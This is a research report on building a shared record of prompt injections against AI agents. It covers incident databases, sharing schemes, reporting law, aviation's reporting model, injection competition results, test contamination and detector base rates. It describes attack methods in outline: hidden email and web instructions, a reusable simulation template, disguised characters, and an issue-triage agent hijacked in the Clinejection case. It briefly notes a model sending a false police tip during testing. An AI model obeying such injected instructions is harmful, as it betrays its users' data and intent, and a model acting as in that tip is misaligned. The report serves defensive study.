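*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between a harm and a public database, and the biases at each filter multiply. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, the information has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

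Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. If a fatal crash of a driverless car has a 90% chance of passing each of the four filters, it has a 66% chance of entering the database. Suppose instead that an injection makes a company's email agent send a confidential file to a stranger. If there is a 10% chance that anyone traces the loss to the agent, a 10% chance that the company tells anyone, a 50% chance that the database picks up the report, and a 90% chance that it fits the definition, the chance of inclusion is 0.45%, which makes the crash almost 150 times as likely to appear.

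According to the same framework, the events most likely to be recorded are dramatic, new, clearly caused by AI, and harmful to well-resourced English speakers who complain publicly. Few prompt injections fit that description. A failed attempt gives journalists little to write about, and a company that loses a file to a successful one may never notice.

*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that people submit to the database only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, and almost exclusively from English-language reports. A single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident, so the number of reports doesn't measure public interest. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 39 incidents involving Tesla's systems and 36 involving Facebook's, together about an eighth of the just over 600 incidents in the collection.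 That share may reflect how visible car crashes and social media are more than how dangerous these companies' systems are.

These studies describe the bias but don't measure how many incidents are missing. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between two lists, would not help much because other incident databases, including the OECD's monitor, rely largely on the same news. The overlap would be large even if all of them missed most incidents.

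The Cline case is number 1680 in the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI harm. In the largest web scan, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about nine times that number of injections. Nearly all of those probably harmed nobody and made no news individually, so an incident database is the wrong place to look for them.

### The closest things to a shared record

MITRE, which runs the CVE list, also runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It includes a few dozen case studies, each marked as an incident or an exercise so that readers can tell real attacks from demonstrations. The case studies explain how an attack worked, but they are too few and too carefully written up to provide regular warnings.

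MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing scheme in 2024 to share incidents faster. Anyone can submit an incident, but MITRE explains that only a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes reports based on STIX, a standard format that security software can read. A report can cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker and how someone detected the attack. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up the sharing and to produce vulnerability reports that others could reproduce. It does not appear to have published how many incidents the contributors have received, so outsiders can't tell how much the scheme is used.

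OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, keeps a public table of exploits and incidents involving agents. Each row summarises the impact, names the type of threat and links to further analysis. Anyone can propose a change through GitHub. The table mixes real attacks with flaws that researchers demonstrated, and it depends on someone publishing an analysis first.

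The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, runs a private exchange under an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), among other things. The agreement also covers other adversarial inputs, so it could include injections. Because the members are rivals, the Forum needs legal arrangements, which it says protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law. It planned to try sharing with other AI developers, but it gives no figures. A small company that builds an email agent on a member's model would neither contribute nor receive anything, although its users might be the first to encounter an attack.

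Individuals have also built lists. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a searchable index with more than 7,000 entries, over four times the highest incident number mentioned above. It has a column for CVE numbers, so many of its entries may be software flaws that nobody has exploited. The Moltbook dataset is smaller and covers a single site.

| Scheme | Who can submit | Who can read | How entries are checked | Size |
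|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published report | Anyone | Editors read the reports | Numbers up to at least 1680 |
| ATLAS case studies | Anyone can propose one | Anyone | Staff review and edit | A few dozen |
| AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Trusted contributors | Unclear | Unknown |
| OWASP's table | Anyone, through GitHub | Anyone | Maintainers review changes | No stated total |
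| Forum exchange | Members | Members | Unclear | Unknown |
| Community incident index | Compiled from public disclosures | Anyone | Unclear | Over 7,000 |

The schemes that anyone can read mostly repeat what is already public. The two that could hold unpublished attacks restrict who sees them. That makes sense for a dangerous new technique, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing how well the schemes work.

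### New reporting plans in the United States

In July 2025 the White House ordered the creation of an AI-ISAC, a centre through which companies would exchange warnings about threats to AI. Cybersecurity Dive lists the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the national cyber director's office as the bodies responsible. In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no date for its completion, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened by early December. A separate organisation also uses the name AI-ISAC and announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

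Several other plans appeared in 2026, but none is a public record of injections. In July, the US government set up a group in which AI developers and essential services share information about flaws that AI has found in other software (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). Attacks on the AI itself are not the group's main subject.

In October 2026 a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began planning a system for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence", and that it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Such a system could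 also cover prompt injections, but the reports would go to officials, not directly into a public record.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, is the most detailed federal guidance so far, but its definition of a "control incident" excludes prompt injections. It sets out voluntary steps for incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. An action doesn't count if an attacker directed it. If an agent deletes files because it followed instructions an attacker put in a web page, that is not a control incident, though the same deletion might be one if the agent did it on its own initiative.

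This distinction makes sense for studying how models behave when nobody interferes. But a developer who finds that files have been deleted may not know the cause until someone has examined everything the agent read. An injection record could help identify the cause, and it should accept reports where the cause is still uncertain.

The guidance also covers near misses, events that could easily have become control incidents. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses show which failures repeatedly almost happen. Injections that an agent read and ignored show this too. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says that in November NIST listed sharing incident information among its areas for future work, so NIST's approach is still at an early stage.

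### Why companies hold back

Reporting an attack puts a company at risk and mostly benefits others. A candid report covers what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information is useful to anyone trying to prevent the next attack, but also to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew.

Hoefer's example is a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and informed the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months, although nearly all of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A company that looked less carefully might never have found the tip and so would have avoided the criticism. Counts of reports have the same problem, because a company that searches its logs for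 injections will appear to have a less secure product than one that doesn't.

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits when they share signs of an attack with each other or with the government. The law was due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). An injection's text would probably count as a sign of an attack, but it is less clear that the law would protect a company that published the text.

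Companies have also lost some legal protection for group discussions. A federal council used to let executives talk about incidents without fear of competition law or regulators. Its replacement has no such protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, an information exchange for healthcare companies, said the government had to address the legal risks that keep companies from talking.

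According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the White House task force urged agencies in November to give companies that voluntarily report flaws and incidents in good faith at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility. A presidential memo followed in December, according to Stan's *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat* (2026). Regulatory flexibility would not stop a customer from suing.

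User data is a harder obstacle for agents than for most software. To rerun an attack on an email agent, an evaluator could need material that includes a patient's test results or the terms of a merger. Deleting names may not be enough, because the remaining details can identify the people involved. Changing the text around the attack can also affect whether it works. The log may reveal the developer's instructions and tool permissions too.

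A company could avoid most of this by recreating the attack in an inbox of made-up emails and checking that the attack still works on its agent. It would then submit the reconstruction, labelled as one, and keep the original log private. But this takes staff time, and it isn't possible when the agent's behaviour depended on private details that nobody can imitate.

### What the law requires

Legal duties to report would overcome some of this reluctance, but existing ones are aimed at much more serious events. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which it defines as those that lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This doesn't cover failed attempts, which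 cause none of these harms. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but that duty too applies only when harm has occurred.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The law covers stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and loss of control over a model, but only where someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a danger on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The only incident that counts without harm is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes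 a catastrophe materially more likely. None of these categories covers a web page that tries to make a shopping agent pay $5,000, even if the attempt succeeds.

Ordinary data protection law may cover more cases, because it applies whatever caused the leak. If an injection makes an agent leak personal data, European companies may have to notify a regulator within 72 hours. But the regulator needs to know whose data leaked, not the exact wording of the attack, and has no general duty to publish the report. A shared record would have to rely on voluntary reports for failed attempts and most technical detail.

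### How aviation collects reports of mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach pilots at TWA.

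The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes. Few wanted to confess to the agency that could suspend their licence. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding, and the system has received around two million reports.

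A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker describes what happened and puts their contact details on a separate strip. Two analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, so NASA no longer has a record of who the reporter is. Analysts also remove details such as the airline's name, and the public database gives the time of each event only as a month and a six-hour period. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA can warn the FAA or a manufacturer without naming the reporter.

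The returned strip is also the pilot's proof of having filed a report, which the FAA requires for leniency. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will not normally impose a fine or suspension, provided the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must not have had another in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Crimes and accidents are not protected, and NASA passes reports about them to the authorities with the names attached.

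The reports still don't show how often mistakes happen. Pilots who fear a penalty have an extra reason to report, pilots who never noticed a mistake can't report it, and NASA doesn't verify each account. But the system collects reports of events that caused no harm, which news-based databases mostly miss.

### What an AI scheme could copy

Separation from the regulator is probably the easiest part to copy. A university or non-profit could receive the reports, with a written agreement that its sponsors can't see who sent them. The leaders of the White House task force instead want companies to report to the government, and they have warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's article on the task force's first meeting. This approach may produce reports of events that would become public anyway, but it gives companies little reason to report a failed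 attack voluntarily.

Protection from penalties is harder to provide because AI companies don't fear any single agency as much as pilots fear the FAA. A company might face privacy regulators in several countries, customers' lawyers and its own shareholders, and no one can promise protection on behalf of all of them. People who report injections may need less protection than pilots, who report their own mistakes, because someone who finds a hostile web page has usually done nothing wrong. Most reports of attempts could therefore go ahead without any new law. Protection matters most to companies whose agents obeyed an injection, and their reports contain the best evidence of harm.

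An AI scheme would also have to word the exception for crimes differently. Many injections are attempts at fraud or theft, so excluding every report about a crime would exclude most of the important reports. The exception should cover only crimes committed by the reporter.

Removing identities works well in aviation because thousands of flights a day resemble each other. Far fewer companies make agents, so a report that describes the tools, the model and the way the agent failed may identify the product without naming it. Developers of similar products need those details. The scheme's operators could publish the attack text at once and withhold the product description until the maker had fixed the fault, or they could describe the affected products only in general terms. A reporter's employer might still recognise the case. The scheme could reliably hide the reporting employee's name, but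 not always the company's.

Full anonymity would make it easier to plant false reports in the record. Once NASA has returned the strip that identifies a reporter, nobody can find all the reports that person sent. The operators of an injection record might need to do so after discovering a dishonest contributor. Each vetted contributor could have a random number stored with their reports, while a separate organisation holds the list linking numbers to names. The operators could then withdraw every report under one number without learning whose it was. But as long as the list exists, a court may be able to demand it, so contributors would have a weaker promise of confidentiality than NASA gives pilots.

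## Attack collections from prompt injection competitions

Companies rarely publish the injections that reach their agents, so evaluators mostly use attacks that people invent for competitions. The organisers build a simulated agent, choose a harmful action and offer prizes to anyone who can make the agent take it. Because they run the agent, they have a log of what the model did after reading each attack, which web scans can't provide.

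### Three competitions

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which participants emailed a simulated user whose AI assistant could read and send mail. They succeeded if the assistant sent a message the user hadn't asked for. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a larger competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. It had 44 scenarios and accepted direct and indirect attacks. In one scenario, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and participants had to get it to buy the user a gun.

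In late 2025, Gray Swan held a competition for indirect prompt injections only, with 41 scenarios and 13 models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

| | LLMail | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 839 | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 461,640 | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
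| Successes | under 1% of attempts in the first phase | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| What checked success | a program | language models, with experts for appeals | a program and a language model |

The published success rates are hard to compare because they use different denominators. In the spring competition, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and a session can probably include several attempts. Indirect attacks succeeded much more often than direct ones, at 27.1% against 5.7%.

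In the late 2025 competition, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results don't show that models had improved since the spring, because the scenarios and models were different and participants now also had to hide the attack from the user.

### How the organisers checked success

The LLMail check was simple because a program can detect whether the assistant called the tool for sending email. It is harder to check whether an attack stayed hidden. In one of the late 2025 scenarios, a marketing email tells an agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A program first checked whether the agent had marked the message. A language model then scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it revealed the attack, and the attack had to score above 7 on each.

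The organisers removed the injection from the text that this judge read, so participants couldn't address the judge directly. A shared record could use the same method when its judges assess what an agent did, but not when they decide whether a text is an injection.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those attempts also passed the second check. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures work out to roughly 2% of attempts and a quarter of those. The published rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore leaves out most of the attempts in which it took the harmful action, because the user might have noticed.

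A single success is also weak evidence that an attack will work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, about the same share as on some much weaker models. A label such as "worked on this model" should therefore include the number of successes and tries.

### Attacks that work on other models

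Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks transfer by running a selection of 2,679 successful ones on 15 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. The share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model.

How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An entry for an injection that beat a resistant model is therefore a warning to many companies, while a success against a weak model is little evidence that stronger ones are vulnerable. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and participants could reuse on one model what had worked on another, which may exaggerate transfer.

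Some wordings work almost anywhere with small changes. One template, which tells the model it is inside a simulation with a control panel, accounts for 63 of the selected attacks. These attacks cover 21 scenarios and nine models, and all came from one participant. As with votes on PhishTank, a few people can strongly affect what a collection contains.

### What the organisers published

The LLMail organisers released every submission and the challenge's code, hoping researchers would use them to develop structural defences. Anyone can recheck the organisers' results or train a detector on the data. Attackers can also use the data, and some of the attacks worked on newer models too.

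Gray Swan was more cautious. For the spring 2025 competition, it planned to release test cases but keep a private leaderboard, to prevent misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. After the late 2025 competition, it published the simulated environments, so anyone can test their own attacks in them. It published only 95 attack texts, all of which had worked on Qwen3 VL but not on any of the closed models, whose weights are private.

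Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. The British and American government AI institutes received everything. Other researchers can ask for an evaluation on a private set of 2,679 attacks.

These rules keep the most dangerous texts away from casual attackers. But the public sample is only about 1% of the successful attacks, and Gray Swan chose it because it was weak. A detector that catches all 95 attacks in the sample may still miss the ones that matter most, and its maker can't find out without Gray Swan's help. Sharing attacks with developers can also make later tests misleading, because a company that trains on them will probably do better on tests built from similar attacks, even if its models are no safer against new kinds of attack.

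### What each kind of collection can answer

Competitions show whether skilled people with many tries can make a particular model do a particular thing. The AI centre at NIST, which took part in the late 2025 competition, values them as a way to see how well systems withstand attackers. Competitions don't show what criminals want, because the organisers choose the goals. Nor do they show how often an attack would work in real life, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and Gray Swan asked companies to switch off the filters that normally protect their models.

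Collections from live sites show which injections people plant and where. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of one month's web archive, so they can estimate how common a wording is in that archive. Competition data can't support such an estimate because participants choose which scenarios to attack and how often to repeat an idea. But most live texts are crude copies of a few templates, and their writers may never have tested them, so they are an easy test of whether a model resists injection.

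Neither kind of collection shows how often real agents obey injections. Measuring that would take logs from agents in use. Evaluators could still combine the two kinds of collection. An injection found in the wild shows what someone wanted an agent to do and where they could put the text, and a competition could then test how well a skilled attacker would do with the same goal and placement.

Gray Swan is also moving closer to real products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the indirect competition, the latest in August 2026, and describes a three-week bug bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that customers use. These attacks will have to get past real defences, though the participants will still be working for prizes.

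### Why a fixed set of attacks misleads

Once organisers have collected attacks, they can easily run the same ones on every new model. But the results become less reliable over time, partly because developers train on the attacks, deliberately or by accident. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives an example from a coding test. After answering one question, a base model (one that hasn't yet had its final training) wrote out the next four questions with their solutions, and reproduced a spelling mistake. The researchers hadn't given it those questions, so it had almost certainly seen the test in training.

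*Gate AI* (2026) argues that popular injection datasets are almost certainly in the training data of any detector built on a recent language model. This is a reasonable inference from how widely the datasets circulate. Training on known attacks can make a model safer, but testing it on the same attacks doesn't measure how it would handle unfamiliar ones. *Gate AI* suggests testing on attacks that appeared after the model's training data ends, which requires a steady supply of new attacks with reliable dates.

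Near-duplicates cause a related problem even if nobody trains on the published test. Researchers often split a collection at random, then train a detector on one part and test it on the other. The 461,640 LLMail attempts contain only 208,095 different texts, and many of those are small revisions of each other. A random split could put one participant's twelfth version in the training set and the thirteenth in the test set. *LLMail-Inject* therefore splits the data by team and by phase of the competition.

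The same attack can also appear in separate datasets, because people copy attacks from one to another. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes a check for this that compares each dataset with all the others, looking for shared runs of 7 or 13 tokens and for texts with very similar meanings.

Removing copies isn't always enough. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts. When the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, a detector rated a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin tested on a collection left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%, so the detector misranked about 22 times as many pairs. With four different language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

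The detectors had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. This helps in an ordinary test because 11 of the collections contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. With LLMail left out of training, one version of the detector classified 71% of LLMail's prompts correctly and another 29%. A detector might similarly learn to recognise a shared record's formatting if developers took all their attacks from the record and all their harmless examples from somewhere else.

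Attackers can also adapt their texts once they know how a defence works, which a fixed set of attacks can't do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For two defences that add instructions or markers to the prompt, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adapted ones.

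Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so their figures describe what a determined attacker could achieve and overstate the danger from someone who copies an attack from a website. A record of observed attacks is better suited to testing defences against copied attacks. If a defence fails against known attacks, that is a clear warning, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

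### When 1 page in 100,000 carries an injection

Phishing researchers have worked on several of these problems. For *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) collected about 250,000 phishing pages and 367,000 harmless ones. They opened each reported address in a real browser within minutes. Every page in their test set is newer than every page in the training set, and they dropped test pages that closely resembled a training page. They also applied their cleaning rules to an older dataset and rejected about 65% of its phishing samples, mostly because the saved page had a title such as "404 Not Found".

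The test set was still unrealistic in one respect, because 46% of its pages were phishing. Dalton and colleagues therefore made it harder and drew many smaller sets from it with much lower shares of phishing pages. The table shows their best detector's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) when they set it to catch 90% of the phishing pages.

| Share of pages that were phishing | Precision |
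|---|---|
| 24% | 97% |
| 5% | 86% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 16% |
| 0.05% | 9% |

Every row uses the same detector. Judging from these figures, it flagged roughly 0.5% to 0.8% of harmless pages throughout, but as phishing became rarer, false alarms came to outnumber correct ones.

Injections on public websites are rarer still. Suppose 1 page in 100,000 carries one, which is close to the rate in the largest web scan. A detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pages. In a million pages there are 10 injections, and the detector finds nine of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,990 harmless pages. Its precision is

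9 / (9 + 5,000) = 0.18%.

On the web, someone checking the alarms would have to read more than 550 pages to find one injection. On a test set with equal numbers of injections and harmless pages, the same detector would have a precision of 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.005), or 99.4%.

For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about nine harmless pages in a million. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, its makers would have to test it on about 330,000 harmless pages to be 95% sure that its false alarm rate was that low. A record that keeps only confirmed injections can't provide any harmless pages, so its operators should also keep the reports that reviewers reject.

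### What developers report about their models

By July 2026, when Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5, it had stopped using the attacks from the spring 2025 competition. Recent Claude models resisted nearly all of them, so the scores no longer distinguished one model from another. Anthropic replaced them with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios from an early 2026 round of the indirect competition, selecting attacks that had worked on many models.

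An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single try against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, so 15 independent tries at that rate would succeed about 38% of the time. The observed 20.0% suggests that successes are concentrated in some scenarios, and an average doesn't show which ones.

The card also warns that fixed sets of attacks can give false confidence, and it reports tests with other attacks. In one, an automated attacker had 200 tries in each of 40 coding scenarios. When Opus 5 reasoned before answering and had no additional safeguards, only 0.56% of the tries worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios.

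Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. On the competition attacks, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 2.6% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. In a browser test with attacks by professional testers and no additional safeguards, 29.7% of tries worked on Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no tries worked on either model.

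The three versions of GPT-5.6 show a similar reversal. In OpenAI's own tests with indirect attacks, Luna was the most resistant version at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In Anthropic's results on the competition attacks, Luna was the least resistant, at 43.9% within 15 tries, and Sol was the most resistant. Both orders could be right, because the tests used different attacks and settings. But a buyer who saw only one set of results could easily choose the wrong model for their purpose.

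Anthropic ran largely the same tests on the later Claude Fable 5.1, but included a product feature that can pass a blocked request to an older model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that system card, reports that resistance to indirect injection improved. Part of any improvement may come from this feature rather than the new model.

None of these results appears to rely on injections found in the wild. The attacks in the Opus 5 tests came from competition participants, professional testers and automated tools. OpenAI used another of its models to generate direct attacks, and TechRepublic doesn't mention any attacks observed in the wild. Developers may well test on observed attacks privately, but the published figures don't show how their models handle the injections already on the web.

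### What evaluators need from an entry

To be useful in such tests, an entry for an observed attack needs the saved page, the user's task, a description of the harness, and a definition of success that a program can check. For a page containing a request that agents make a cryptocurrency payment, success could be defined as a call to the payment tool with the attacker's wallet as the recipient. The test should report separately whether the agent told its user about the payment.

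Each test result should record the model version, the number of tries and successes, which filters were on, and whether the model reasoned before answering. Filters and reasoning can both affect the outcome.

To count attacks, a record needs each attack's template and the date it was first seen. Evaluators could also use the template to keep near-copies from appearing in both halves of a data split, and the date to choose attacks newer than a model's training data.

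A held-out set of live injections would be difficult to keep. The record's operators can withhold an entry, but if the text is on a public website, developers' crawlers may already have collected it for training. Injections from private emails or decoy inboxes would stay out of training data for longer, provided the people who supplied them agreed to keep them private and the attacker didn't post the same text publicly.

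## What carries over from these systems, and whether publication helps attackers

The eight cases differ most in who judges the reports and in how much outsiders can see.

| System | Who reports | Who decides | How fast | What is public | How people abused it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scan by Khodayari and colleagues | Researchers searching an archive | Two trained reviewers | Months | Texts and labels, no addresses | A site can show an injection only to agents |
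| PhishTank | Registered members | Members, by weighted vote | Median from 4 hours to 35 days | Addresses and verdicts | One party can vote through many accounts |
| VirusTotal | Anyone with a file or address | About 70 detectors; users choose a threshold | Labels come with the scan, then keep changing | Labels | Attackers revise files until few detectors flag them |
| DShield | Volunteers' firewalls and decoys | Nobody; software adds up the reports | Hours | Totals without contributors' names | Attackers can locate the sensors |
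| CVE | Researchers and software makers | Organisations that assign the numbers | Often up to 90 days, by agreement | A description and a reference | A leak can reach attackers before users have the fix |
| OpenSSF's package reports | Mostly security companies and GitHub | Contributors, then a reviewer | No fixed time | Names, versions and hashes, no code | A false report can block a popular package |
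| AI Incident Database | Anyone with a published article | Editors | After the news coverage | Descriptions and articles | One prolific submitter can skew it |
| Competitions | Participants | A program, a language model or both | During the contest | From 95 texts to every submission | Developers can train on the test, and attackers can copy it |

In most of these systems, the data comes from fewer independent sources than the totals suggest. A few moderators cast most of PhishTank's votes, and groups of VirusTotal's detectors change their labels together. In the late 2025 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked across many scenarios and models, and four of the five came from one participant each. Operators can only correct for this if they know where each report and label came from, as GitHub does when it skips its own reports. The public mostly doesn't need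 that information, and storing it can expose the people who report, as DShield and NASA's aviation scheme show.

Operators can withdraw a label after publishing it, but they can't take back a published text. The false entry about FastAPI lasted seven hours, whereas nobody could take back the PHP fix that Chainguard released early. A record can therefore publish provisional labels quickly and review the texts for longer before releasing them, as long as someone answers appeals. Appeals matter because a label can stay up after it stops being true, as when PhishTank still listed the Australian college ten months after its website was clean.

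The public systems may also look worse than the private ones because outsiders could check them. Researchers found PhishTank's wrong verdicts and AWS's faulty reports in public data. Nobody outside the Frontier Model Forum can check its exchange that way, so a record open only to approved members would lose a useful source of corrections.

### Where injections differ from older kinds of abuse

OpenSSF can describe malware safely because turning a description into a working program takes a lot of work, but turning a description of an injection into a new one takes much less. The organisers of *LLMail-Inject* had GPT-5.4 sort successful attacks into 12 families of technique, such as posing as an authority. The model then used this list to write 500 new attacks, of which 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 probably knew some of these techniques already, so it might have had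 some success without the list. Still, leaving out the payload gives less protection for injections than for malware. Sharing hashes also helps less, because changing one word produces a new hash.

A CVE record can list the affected versions of a product, but the effect of an injection depends on the model and the harness. When the same organisers replayed their attacks on GPT-4o, 58% worked in the original email assistant and 37% when the model was set up as a coding agent. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, call such weaknesses "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched", because following instructions in ordinary language is also what makes a model useful. They store each attack scenario with the model's full input at that step, the place where the attack goes and a way to score the result. This dependence on context makes it harder to carry over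 CVE's practice of using one number for one fault with one fix, or VirusTotal's practice of labelling a file on its own.

Reviewers of software packages can ignore what an author claims to intend, because code that secretly sends out a user's details is harmful either way. Ignoring intent works badly for injections. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of them tell the model to abandon its task, whether the writer wants to sabotage a scraper or keep a biography out of training data. Wording typical of jailbreaks appears in 61% of the texts meant to protect data and 46% of the disruptive ones, although some texts belong to both groups. A filter that treated aggressive wording as malicious would therefore flag texts from many site owners who are only refusing to let AI use their work. PhishTank's voting system would have trouble too, because votes on whether such a text is malicious would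 largely reflect what the voters think of scraping.

Finally, the reader of a record may be an agent. Defanging works for phishing links because a browser needs the exact address, but it is less reliable for injections because a language model can often understand garbled text. Leading teams in the LLMail competition deliberately disguised characters. A warning above the text isn't enough either. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of runs and small models in 5%, and models sometimes followed the injection even after detecting it.

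The same danger applies to incoming reports. *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), explains that the AI agent that sorted Cline's GitHub issues could run commands, and that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue. A record of injections that used an agent with similar powers to sort its submissions would face this attack every day, because people would be sending it injections.

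### Would a public record arm attackers?

A record would do more harm than good in this way only if attackers read it, learned things they couldn't easily find elsewhere, and used them while they still worked. Defenders would also have to gain less from it than attackers did.

Some attackers would read a public record. Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately on 1 January 2026 and tested it the next day in a public copy of Cline's code. On 28 January, 12 days before Khan published an article about the technique, someone used it on Cline itself. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that this person copied Khan's test text and was probably a bug hunter, partly because the unauthorised version of Cline installed a legitimate program instead of malware. Computer Weekly reports that Google saw a "handful" of low-effort attempts by hostile groups to use publicly known jailbreaks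 on Gemini, but Google's web scan found little use of published data theft prompts. The known readers seem to be opportunists, although more careful ones would be harder to notice.

It is less clear that attackers would learn much. Anyone can find injections on public websites by searching for common phrases. Khan points out that a security company had already described the mistake in Cline's setup, and that a tool for the later steps of the attack was also public. But a record that marks which texts succeeded could save attackers a lot of trial and error. LLMail teams that got past a detector based on a language model failed 506 times on average before their first success, compared with 89 times for a simpler text classifier. And an injection from a private inbox may not be available anywhere else.

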